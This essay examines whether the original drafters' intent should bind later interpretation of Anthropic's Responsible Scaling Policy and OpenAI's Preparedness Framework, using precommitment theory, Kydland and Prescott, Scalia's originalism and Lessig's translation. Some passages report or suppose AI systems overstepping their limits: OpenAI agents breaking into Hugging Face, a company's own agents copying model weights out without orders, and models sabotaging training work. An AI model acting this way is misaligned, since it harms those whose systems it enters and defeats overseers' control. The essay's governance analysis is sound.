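# Should the original drafters' intent bind later interpretation of AI safety policies?

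## What AI safety policies say, who interprets them and how they change

An AI safety policy sets out how a company that builds advanced AI models will manage the most severe risks from them, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies adopted their policies voluntarily and describe them as living documents that they expect to revise.

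The people who apply such a policy are often not the people who wrote it. Staff leave, boards turn over, and even an author who stays may read a provision differently once a finished model is waiting for release. This raises the question of how far the drafters' intent should bind those who come later, which lawyers also ask about old constitutions and philosophers about old promises. Here, "drafters" are the people who wrote or approved a provision when the company adopted it. "Successors" are those who later apply, interpret or revise it, including drafters who are still at the company but now work under other pressures.

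### The if-then form

The early policies make a conditional promise. The developer sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, names the safeguards the model then needs, and commits to a consequence if they are missing. In the first RSP the consequence was a pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, Anthropic committed to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, dropped the commitment to hold to this regardless of what rivals do.

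OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

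The framework also contains an escape clause. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI had to apply the Critical provision in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and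 reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. That pause was partly a response to a separate incident in which OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller-scale training continued. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI released the model two days later, along with a *Safety overview* (2026).

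Each of those steps required interpretation. Someone had to decide whether "further development" covers every experiment on a model or only the runs that make it more capable, whether work may continue under tighter controls, and how small a risk must be before it counts as sufficiently minimized. The provision's wording alone allows more than one defensible answer to each question.

### Who decides what the words mean

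Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer also proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and receives staff reports of possible violations. But staff can report to another executive instead, and a complaint about the officer's own conduct also goes to at least one board member. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers look at whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

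At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders, reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision. The group has no veto, and OpenAI specified that leadership can decide without it so that it cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members to renewable one-year terms and expects the chair to rotate. OpenAI therefore planned for the framework to be applied by people who had no part in drafting it.

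Neither company's policy gives its interpreters a general rule for deciding whether to read an unclear sentence by its ordinary meaning, by the drafters' aims or in the safer of two ways. The nearest thing in the RSP is a footnote about one phrase, "catastrophic risk", which Anthropic gives its "plain meaning" rather than a statutory definition such as the one in California's SB 53, a state law on advanced AI. When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the framework has the Safety Advisory Group decide but doesn't say how. OpenAI also warned readers not to treat its examples of safeguards as a "definitive checklist", but didn't say how to read them instead.

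Legislation does not obviously fill the gap. Anthropic deals with statutory requirements in separate compliance documents. In May 2026, OpenAI likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including for internal practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). The same word may have different meanings in a company's compliance document and its voluntary policy.

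### Reinterpretation and amendment

A company can change what its policy requires in two ways. It can amend the policy, openly changing the words through the policy's own procedure, or reinterpret it, keeping the words but changing what it takes them to require.

To amend the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in governing Anthropic. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog. Reinterpreting the policy can take only a judgment call by the officer, and the policy doesn't require the officer to publish such calls. Some will still become public through the Risk Report that Anthropic now issues every three to six months, which must discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds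 and how its safeguards have changed. But a reader who sees the report's conclusion may not notice that the company reached it by taking an old phrase in a new sense.

The difference in effort is smaller at OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed amendment and makes a recommendation, which then follows the same route as any other decision under the framework. An amendment is still more visible, since readers can compare the new version with the old one.

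An episode at Anthropic shows what quiet reinterpretation can look like. The first RSP specified placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could work on its own, and staff replaced them without amending the policy. In October 2024, the company conceded on its public updates page that an ambiguity in the policy "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update" (Anthropic, 2026). It defended the new tests as a stronger measure of what the old ones were meant to test, which was whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The defence is plausible and the stakes were low. But outsiders know of the episode only because the company reviewed its own conduct and published the result, so they can't infer from it how often such reinterpretations happen.

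In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard (the set of protections for models that could help people make certain weapons) had to withstand. The existing footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic amended it to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. It explained that the weapons risk it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to come about through tricks that defeat the safeguards than through theft. Some may find the reasoning poor, but anyone could read it that day alongside the changed wording.

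The table lists the amendments to date. Anthropic (2026), last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 of the RSP as current. OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework a "Beta".

| Policy and version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| RSP 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New thresholds; less prescriptive tests and safeguards |
| RSP 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two |
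| RSP 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider within the security standard |
| RSP 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Comprehensive rewrite |
| RSP 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; freedom to pause made explicit |
| RSP 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust may request outside review of Risk Reports |
| RSP 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| RSP 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; new rules on scope and redaction of Risk Reports |
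| Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 | First version |
| Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025 | Narrower set of tracked risks; "low" and "medium" levels dropped |
| Preparedness Framework, next version | Rewrite under way in August 2026 | Response to models at or near the Critical thresholds |

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its safety framework again before any model reached a Critical level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August 2026, when the company already suspected that Astra had reached that level. Two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra against the threshold it had set in 2025. When a policy isn't amended in time, its interpreters have to apply the old text to cases that the amendment was meant to address.

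### Three things people call "intent"

Suppose a developer adopted this invented clause in 2023: "We will protect model weights against criminal groups." Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The drafters would have pictured something like a ransomware gang that uses phishing emails, stolen passwords and attacks on unpatched software. Now suppose that some years later such gangs have AI tools that find unknown flaws and chain them into an attack without a person guiding each step. This is plausible, since OpenAI says Astra can do roughly this when it has the right tools and access. What would the clause then require?

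The answer depends on which part of the drafters' thinking counts. One candidate is what they meant by "criminal groups", which was presumably people who steal for gain, as opposed to governments. A gang with AI tools is still a criminal group in that sense, so the clause covers it, and the developer now needs far better security than it did in 2023, although the text has not changed.

Expected application, by contrast, is what the drafters thought the clause would require in the cases they had in mind. That might have been hardware keys for staff logins, tight limits on who can access the model weights, and quick installation of security patches. Successors who treated this list as the content of the clause could follow every item, call themselves compliant, and still lose the weights to a well-equipped criminal group.

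Interpreters can also consider purpose, meaning what the drafters wanted the clause to achieve. If the drafters wanted to keep dangerous models away from people who would misuse them, security has to rise as attackers improve. But they may instead have chosen "criminal groups" to separate the attackers a company can afford to resist from the state agencies it cannot. In that case, successors could argue in good faith that the clause no longer covers a gang with the tools of a state, because the company cannot afford to resist it either. An appeal to purpose can therefore loosen a rule as well as tighten it, depending largely on how broadly the purpose is described.

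All three are facts about the drafters. Outsiders can read the words differently, and such differences can emerge quickly. In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic described one of its thresholds as the point where AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean a doubling in either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. The second is a lower bar, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its results. The drafters were still available to ask, and Anthropic replied that it had meant the pace of capabilities. It amended the text in April 2026, 37 days after the version took effect, and explained in the changelog that the new wording better reflected "our underlying intent".

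### Four views of what successors owe

One view is that successors should carry out the drafters' purposes even where they would now choose differently, because a safety policy is meant to hold under later pressure. The opposite view is that successors should judge each old provision on present evidence and give the drafters' intent no authority. Others set private intent aside and hold the developer to the policy's public meaning, which is what a reasonable outside reader would have understood it to say when the developer published it. A fourth view is that successors should follow the drafters' purpose unless they can show, openly and with reasons, that enough has changed to justify departing from it.

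## The case for binding successors to the drafters' purposes

The first argument for holding successors to the drafters' purposes is that successors apply the policy under more commercial pressure than the drafters faced when writing it. When a developer writes a safety policy, the dangerous model is still hypothetical, and it is easy to promise to pause. When somebody has to apply the policy, the model exists, a release is waiting, and a strict reading may mean losing revenue or the lead over a rival. OpenAI released Astra two days after declaring its safeguards sufficient. That doesn't show that the launch swayed the judgment, but whoever made it knew what the company stood to lose by deciding otherwise.

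Philosophers call it precommitment when someone limits their own later choices because they expect to choose badly under pressure. The stock example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens, though their song drew sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them not to release him until the ship had passed the island, however much he begged. The social theorist Jon Elster based an account of rational self-binding on this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). As Verbeek (2007) restates it, a person commits herself when something she does now removes some of her later options, and when tying herself down now is easier than holding out would be then. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional version of the claim, in which a calm ("cold") decision forestalls later emotional ("hot") ones. Applied to safety policies,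 the drafters make the cold decision to forestall hot ones by their successors.

Spinoza applied the story of Ulysses to government, in a passage Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He wrote that kings tell their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law, so a judge who refuses one is still obeying the king. Ulysses likewise thanked his crew afterwards for "carrying out his original intention so obediently". By the same reasoning, a Responsible Scaling Officer who reads a provision strictly, against the wishes of executives who want to launch, is serving the company that adopted it.

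But the crew had heard two conflicting orders from Ulysses. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. One answer is that they should follow the first order because Ulysses gave it expecting that he would later beg to be untied. If the ship had caught fire, they should have untied him, because he had said nothing about fires. By the same reasoning, a safety provision should bind successors when they want to depart from it for a reason the drafters expected, such as a rival catching up or the safeguards delaying a product.

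### What silent reinterpretation undoes

A policy document, unlike a rope, cannot restrain someone who disagrees with it. Elster did not count mere "decisions to decide" as precommitment, because a person who only resolves to be firm has set up nothing outside his own head to hold him. A rule that the company may redefine under pressure is little better. If a developer has promised to stop when a model becomes dangerous, but the people who want to continue may decide what "dangerous" means once the model is ready, they can choose a definition that lets them continue.

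Publishing a safety policy puts some outside pressure on the developer to keep to it. Elster described a smoker who tells his friends that he is quitting. He can still buy cigarettes, but he can no longer smoke them without sarcastic comments. Elster thought such public bets were among the most important ways of binding oneself, since physically removing an option is usually impossible or too expensive. Similarly, a developer that has published a safety policy can still lower its safeguards, but not without comment from staff, journalists and regulators.

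Silent reinterpretation lets a developer change its commitments unnoticed, which publishing the policy otherwise prevents. People who favour fidelity to the drafters' purposes can therefore accept a policy that changes often, as long as it changes openly. In their view, successors who think a provision is mistaken should propose new words, get them approved, publish them and take the criticism, rather than decide that the old words had meant something else. Anthropic amended the RSP four times between April and July 2026, so its amendment procedure can't be very burdensome.

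The ease of amendment also limits what fidelity can achieve. Elster later worried that framers who leave a way out, so that their constitution will not become a suicide pact, may also spoil it as a device for preventing suicide. A company under enough pressure can amend a provision that it would otherwise have reinterpreted. Faithful interpretation guarantees that outsiders find out about the change, but not that the safeguard survives.

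### Why a clear-headed successor also abandons the plan

Economics supplies a version of this argument that does not rely on successors judging badly. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that well-meaning officials who understand the effects of their actions can still do worse by choosing what is best at each moment than by following a rule.

Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People who expect this build on the plain, and the government then builds the dams, so decisions that each made sense at the time lead to a result nobody wanted. These people would have lived elsewhere if they had been sure that no protection would come.

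The mathematics needs only two periods. The government chooses a policy $\pi_1$ in the first and $\pi_2$ in the second, and private people make decisions $x_1$ and $x_2$. The function $S$ measures how well society does, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ describe how people's decisions respond to policy. Because people look ahead, $x_1$ depends on $\pi_2$ as well as $\pi_1$. When the second period arrives, $x_1$ lies in the past. A government that does what is best from there treats it as fixed and chooses $\pi_2$ so that

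$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0.$$

The best plan drawn up at the start satisfies a longer condition:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0.$$

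The extra term is the effect of the expected later policy on earlier decisions, multiplied by the value of those decisions to society. The government that decides afresh leaves this term out. The background paper for the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, which Kydland and Prescott shared, treats this problem of consistency over time as the key insight of their article. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result requires few assumptions and holds even in a society of identical households, with no despot and no conflict of goals.

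For an AI developer, $\pi_2$ is what the company does when a model crosses a capability threshold. The earlier decisions, $x_1$, are those other people made because they expected the company to keep its word. A researcher may have joined the company, a legislator may have held back a stricter bill, or a rival may have made a matching promise. Successors who weigh only what they can still change will ignore these decisions, since the researcher has already joined and the legislator has already held back the bill. But if nobody acted differently because of the policy, the extra term is zero and Kydland and Prescott give no reason to stick to the policy.

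A second example in their article is a model of the economy in which unemployment drops below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Officials are tempted to create surprise inflation, but people learn to expect it despite any promise to keep inflation low. The country ends up with excessive inflation and no less unemployment. Similarly, outsiders who expect a developer to reinterpret its policy under pressure will discount the policy from the day it appears, and the developer loses the benefit of its promise even if it later behaves well.

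Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules that the public can easily understand, "so it is obvious when a policymaker deviates from the policy". They also wanted the rules to change slowly except in emergencies, and suggested that Congress could pass tax and monetary rules that took effect only after two years. Anthropic's RSP has no comparable delay.

The economic argument relies on a preference for simple rules, which creates some difficulty for the view that successors should follow purposes. Outsiders can compare conduct with a policy's wording far more easily than with what its drafters were trying to achieve. The argument therefore supports binding successors to something fixed, but it tends to favour a provision's wording over its purpose where the two differ.

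### Were the drafters any better?

The contrast between calm drafters and successors under pressure makes the drafters look more impartial than they were. A strict-sounding policy could help a young company recruit researchers who worried about AI and give it a good name with lawmakers. The drafters could also promise a lot because somebody else would be in charge when the promises became hard to keep, so they may have promised more than they would have been willing to carry out themselves.

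A promise made out of self-interest can still be worth keeping, however. Kydland and Prescott imagine workers who control a country's government and adopt a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' property. The workers do this for their own benefit, since people who feel safe from expropriation save more, and the extra capital raises wages. They get this benefit only if they respect the limit after the saving has happened. If a developer gained staff and goodwill by promising to pause, it has already received its benefit from the promise, which makes the promise harder to dismiss.

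The objection is more damaging to claims about what the drafters meant. Somebody writing partly to impress may choose a phrase because it sounds firm but leaves leeway, and a successor faithful to that drafter's intent would have the same leeway. The best reply available to defenders of fidelity is to separate the motive for making a promise from the purpose of the provision. The drafters may have wanted a security clause in the policy because it would attract recruits, but the purpose of the clause was to keep thieves away from the model, and successors have to carry out that purpose.

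### Binding oneself and binding other people

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects the whole comparison between a constitution and Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, sets out Waldron's two main objections. The first is that Ulysses could disown his later wishes because he knew the Sirens' song would derange him, whereas a later majority of citizens disagrees with the constitution's drafters in good faith, and nothing makes the earlier opinion the community's real one. The second is that Ulysses' crew had exact instructions, but judges have to interpret abstract principles, so the citizens end up under the judgment of the judges. Waldron made a similar point about a drinker who hands his car keys to a friend, since the friend, not the drinker, has to decide that evening whether to give them back.

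Elster himself came to accept much of this. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that politicians never want to tie their own hands, only other people's. Elster found the remark too stark but closer to the truth than his old view that constitutions are mainly acts of self-binding. He pointed out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. Thomas Jefferson had similarly complained to James Madison that the dead should have no power over the living.

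Unlike a nation, a company is one continuing promisor. The same Anthropic published a policy in 2023 and applied it in 2026, and it kept whatever benefits the promise had brought. Elster's deeper reason for doubt was that no part of a society has a natural claim to speak for the whole, but a company has people who can speak for it. Otherwise it could not sign a lease or borrow money. Its managers also chose to work there, while most citizens were born under their constitution. An executive who takes over a published safety policy is in roughly the same position as one who takes over a ten-year supply contract.

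This reply works for promises to outsiders but less well inside the company, where Seip's remark still applies. A safety team that writes a demanding clause may be trying to constrain the product team, which may sincerely think the clause is a mistake. Neither team's judgment is impaired in the way the Sirens' song impaired Ulysses's.

Kis argues that precommitment can be justified without calling anyone irrational, as long as one procedure is more likely than another to produce correct decisions. The case for fidelity then need only show that fixed purposes plus open amendment lead to fewer serious mistakes than letting whoever is responsible for the launch decide what the old words require. It doesn't have to assume that successors are greedy or panicked. But this is a claim about how companies behave, and it could be false. Waldron thought that a procedure for delaying decisions could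 deal with short outbreaks of public hysteria. Delay might also help with the excitement of a single launch, but commercial competition can last for years.

### Restraining the interpreter

Waldron's point about judgment still holds, because nobody who applies a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" has instructions as exact as the crew's. In *Originalism*, a lecture on constitutional law, U.S. Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia (1989) considered how to discipline such judgments. He complained that judges had often ruled according to what they currently thought the Constitution should mean, though in the past they had at least "had the decency to lie" about it.

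Antonin Scalia defended original meaning as "the lesser evil", and much of his argument was about the alternatives. He argued that people who reject original meaning agree only on what they reject. Judges who apply society's fundamental values instead might find them in Plato, Locke, Rawls or the latest Gallup poll, and with that much choice they will find it hard not to end up with their own preferences. A company officer interpreting a safety policy has the same problem. If the officer has to justify a reading by what the drafters were guarding against, colleagues can look at the drafts and object that the reading is wrong, but if the officer may choose whatever reading seems best overall, they can only say that they would have chosen differently.

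Scalia also argued that freer interpretation can narrow people's rights as well as expand them. He used *Coy v. Iowa*, in which two girls testified about sexual abuse from behind a screen that hid the defendant from them. The Court held that this violated the defendant's right to confront the witnesses against him, at least without a specific finding that these girls needed the protection. Modern society may well care more about the emotional trauma of young witnesses than society did in 1791, so judges who applied modern values could have allowed the screen in every such case and narrowed the right. Scalia called this kind of interpretation "a two-way street". Similarly, if AI companies can read their policies freely so that safeguards grow with the danger, they can use the same freedom to weaken those safeguards.

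Scalia conceded two problems with his method. The historical research is hard, and some of the results would be medicine "too strong to swallow", since practices that people now find inhumane may have been acceptable when the text was written. Both problems are milder for a safety policy. The research is easier because the documents are only a few years old, although the drafters may have had different intentions. A board can also replace an intolerable provision without the supermajorities that the Constitution requires for amendments.

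The method may not restrain people who don't want restraint. Purcell (2019) argues that Scalia set originalism aside when it suited him, as when he wrote that the Court must "follow the trajectory of the First Amendment" on free speech. But Scalia had eight colleagues who could outvote him, and his reasons were on the public record. Under the RSP, the officer who interprets the policy also approves decisions to deploy models, and need not publish the interpretation. A historical standard is of limited use unless someone else can check how the officer applied it.

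Scalia looked to what the Constitution's text meant in 1789, which differs somewhat from the purposes of the people who wrote it. His argument shows why an interpreter needs a fixed standard outside his own preferences. Either the drafters' purposes or the policy's public meaning could be that standard.

### Fidelity without rigidity

The obvious objection to binding successors to the drafters' purposes is that it would tie a fast-moving technology to the assumptions of 2023. The best-known answer comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose *Fidelity in Translation* (1993) compared a judge who reads an old constitution to a translator. A translator who replaces each word with its dictionary equivalent can lose the meaning of a sentence, and a judge who applies old words in the old way can lose the meaning of a clause when the world has changed. Sometimes the reading has to change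 to preserve the meaning. Lessig went through ten cases in which American courts had changed their reading of an unamended text, and argued that fidelity of this kind best explained them.

The interpreter of a safety policy asks what the provision did in its original setting, lists the assumptions behind it that have since failed, and picks the reading that serves the same function now. For example, an interpreter could apply these steps to a hypothetical clause from 2023, "We will protect model weights against criminal groups".

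In 2023 the clause kept the weights from being stolen for profit, and this took only ordinary precautions. The table shows which of the drafters' assumptions fail once gangs have AI tools, and the consequences.

| Assumption in 2023 | What has changed | What the same protection now takes |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs rely on known flaws, so quick patching stops most of them | Their tools find flaws for which no patch exists | Defences that keep the weights safe even after a break-in, such as a cap on how much data can leave the servers |
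| A skilled person has to guide each attack, so a gang can run only a few | Software runs many attacks at once | Automatic detection that can cut off access within seconds |
| Whoever logs in is a person with a hardware key | AI agents also have access to internal systems | Limits on each agent as tight as those on staff |

The clause has become a good deal stricter without a change of wording.

Translation can loosen a rule too. The drafters also assumed that stolen weights would run on anyone's computers. If developers found a way to make the weights useless outside their own data centres, theft would matter less, and a faithful reading might require less security.

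The method also can't reach some results. Suppose the developer's own AI agents copy the weights to an outside server without anyone's orders. This worry is realistic, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. But the clause doesn't cover this case, because it was about thieves, and an agent acting alone is not a criminal group. Successors who want a rule against escaping models should write one. Lessig likewise argued that the limits of literary translation would make his method less radical than it first appears.

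Much depends on what goes on the list of failed assumptions. Lessig (1995) later distinguished four grounds for a changed reading. Amendment is the simplest, and synthesis reads older text in light of later amendments. Fact translation responds to changed facts, and structural translation responds to subtler changes in the setting in which judges work, including what people take for granted. Fact translation is fairly safe, because anyone can check whether criminals now have better tools. Structural translation is riskier, because the prevailing opinions of an era are partly political and an interpreter can easily pass off a change of mind as a change of context. "Our leadership now worries less about theft" does not belong on a developer's list. "Competition has become fiercer" is a harder case, because it may be true but is also the pressure that the policy was supposed to withstand.

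The legal scholar Richard Epstein thought Lessig's method of translation unnecessary and asked for careful reading of the text instead. Treanor (1998), in *Translation Without Fidelity*, replied that Epstein's own work on the takings clause, which requires the government to pay for property it takes, came closer to translation than anything else before Lessig. Careful readers of old rules probably do some translating whether or not they call it that, and the translating is easier to criticise when they write down the steps.

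The steps don't settle every dispute about purpose. If the clause was only about attackers that a company could afford to resist, then under translation the developer would no longer have to resist gangs once they had the tools of a state. Defenders of fidelity can answer that the clause mentions criminals but doesn't mention cost, and that the people choosing between the two readings would have to pay for the stricter one. When both readings are plausible, successors should therefore follow the stricter one and amend the policy if they want the looser one. A developer that can't afford the security would then have to announce that it no longer protects its weights against criminal groups, so outsiders would learn about the danger before a theft.

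## The case for judging old provisions afresh

Binding successors to the drafters' purposes assumes that the drafters had a right to decide for them. In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson denied that any generation has such a right. He held that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the world during its lifetime but has no say over it afterwards. He concluded that the dead cannot leave the living debts they must pay or laws they must obey.

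Jefferson even worked out how long a law could last. From French mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at a given time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. After that, the people who had agreed to a law would no longer be a majority, so he concluded that every constitution and law expires after 19 years. By this reasoning, an AI safety policy would expire much sooner. If a company doubles its staff every year, then a year after it adopts a policy, half of its employees will have had no say in it, even if nobody has left.

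Jefferson expected the objection that a later generation can repeal a law it dislikes. He answered that repeal is not as good as expiry because factions, bribes and private interests can stop a majority from getting the change it wants. This part of his argument does not apply well to AI companies. Anthropic's board can approve a change to the RSP at any time, so the drafters' successors already have most of the freedom Jefferson wanted for the living.

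Madison replied on 4 February 1790 that the living inherit the earth with the improvements the dead made to it, and that those who take the improvements also take on the obligations that came with them. Some debts, he wrote, are even incurred mainly for the benefit of later generations, such as the debt from the American Revolution. He also warned that if laws lapsed on a fixed date, the rights that depend on them would lose value as the date approached, and people would stop planning around them.

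Both replies apply to a company that gained staff and goodwill from an early promise that others relied on. But Madison gives no reason to keep a provision that no longer does any good and that nobody relied on.

Jefferson objected to the authority of past drafters over later generations. That objection has less force in a company, where employees can leave, than the objection that drafters can't know the future. Anthropic recalled in 2026 that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the first RSP. By version 3.0, they could browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long tasks on their own.

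### Precedent as a restraint

Successors who stop deferring to the drafters need another constraint to keep them from deciding whatever suits them. Scalia thought that opponents of original meaning had none to offer. The legal scholar David Strauss proposes precedent in *The Living Constitution* (2010).

Strauss argues that American constitutional law has mostly grown as the English common law did, through judges making small adjustments to earlier decisions. The First Amendment's words on free speech have not changed since 1791, but most of the protection Americans now associate with them comes from twentieth-century court decisions. The Supreme Court had ruled against several segregated law schools and graduate programmes before it rejected segregated public schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Strauss thinks this method works better than deference to the drafters, because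 each decision draws on what earlier judges learned. He still relies on the text to settle questions for which a fixed answer matters more than the best answer, such as the length of a president's term.

AI companies have hardly any precedents of this kind, because an unpublished interpretation can't guide or embarrass anyone later. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the RSP, has described something similar on a small scale. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on how its ASL-3 safeguards worked. When staff later wanted to change a safeguard or exempt a customer from it, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the report's next update. Karnofsky thought this discouraged changes that would increase the risk, without ruling them out.

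### How version 3.0 replaced the promise to pause

The February 2026 revision of the RSP is the main case in which successors reassessed an old provision and dropped it. Versions 1 and 2 both qualified the promise to pause with an escape clause, and GovAI traced how the clause broadened. In the first version it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed or was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

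In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it will do on its own from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The table gives both for each threshold. A "strong argument" here is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that the danger is under control.

| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
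| Help expert teams to make new weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Extend protections of that strength to more uses; advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security that can resist states |
| Sabotage important work, for example the training of later models | Describe the models' abilities and tendencies, and how it monitors them | A strong argument that the models will not do this |
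| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Set up security research projects, full records of AI development and tests of the models' behaviour | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, the developer's own chief executive and the models' goals |

Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". GovAI points out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards for future models and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it begins with less demanding ones and raises them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

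Two promises to delay remain. Under the first, if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that meets the research threshold in the last row of the table, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and one secretive rival would be enough to keep the second promise from applying.

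Version 3.0 replaces the general promise to pause with a requirement that Anthropic publish two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for improving the company's safeguards. Anthropic publicly grades itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. One early goal was to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or other models. Anthropic may change the goals, though it says it will try not to lower one just because it failed to reach it.

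The other document is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic must disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on a comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. But outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Researchers at GovAI, who came to view the revision favourably after a negative first reaction, still complained that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

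### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic justified the change mainly as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the careless developers determine the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

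The company had also expected more help from governments. Anthropic says it hoped in 2023 that the world would clearly see the danger by the time models reached the higher thresholds, and that governments would help with safeguards too difficult for one company. But it proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for action, and American politics turned towards competitiveness and growth. The higher safety levels also seemed to require protection that no company could provide alone. The research organisation RAND describes its top security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

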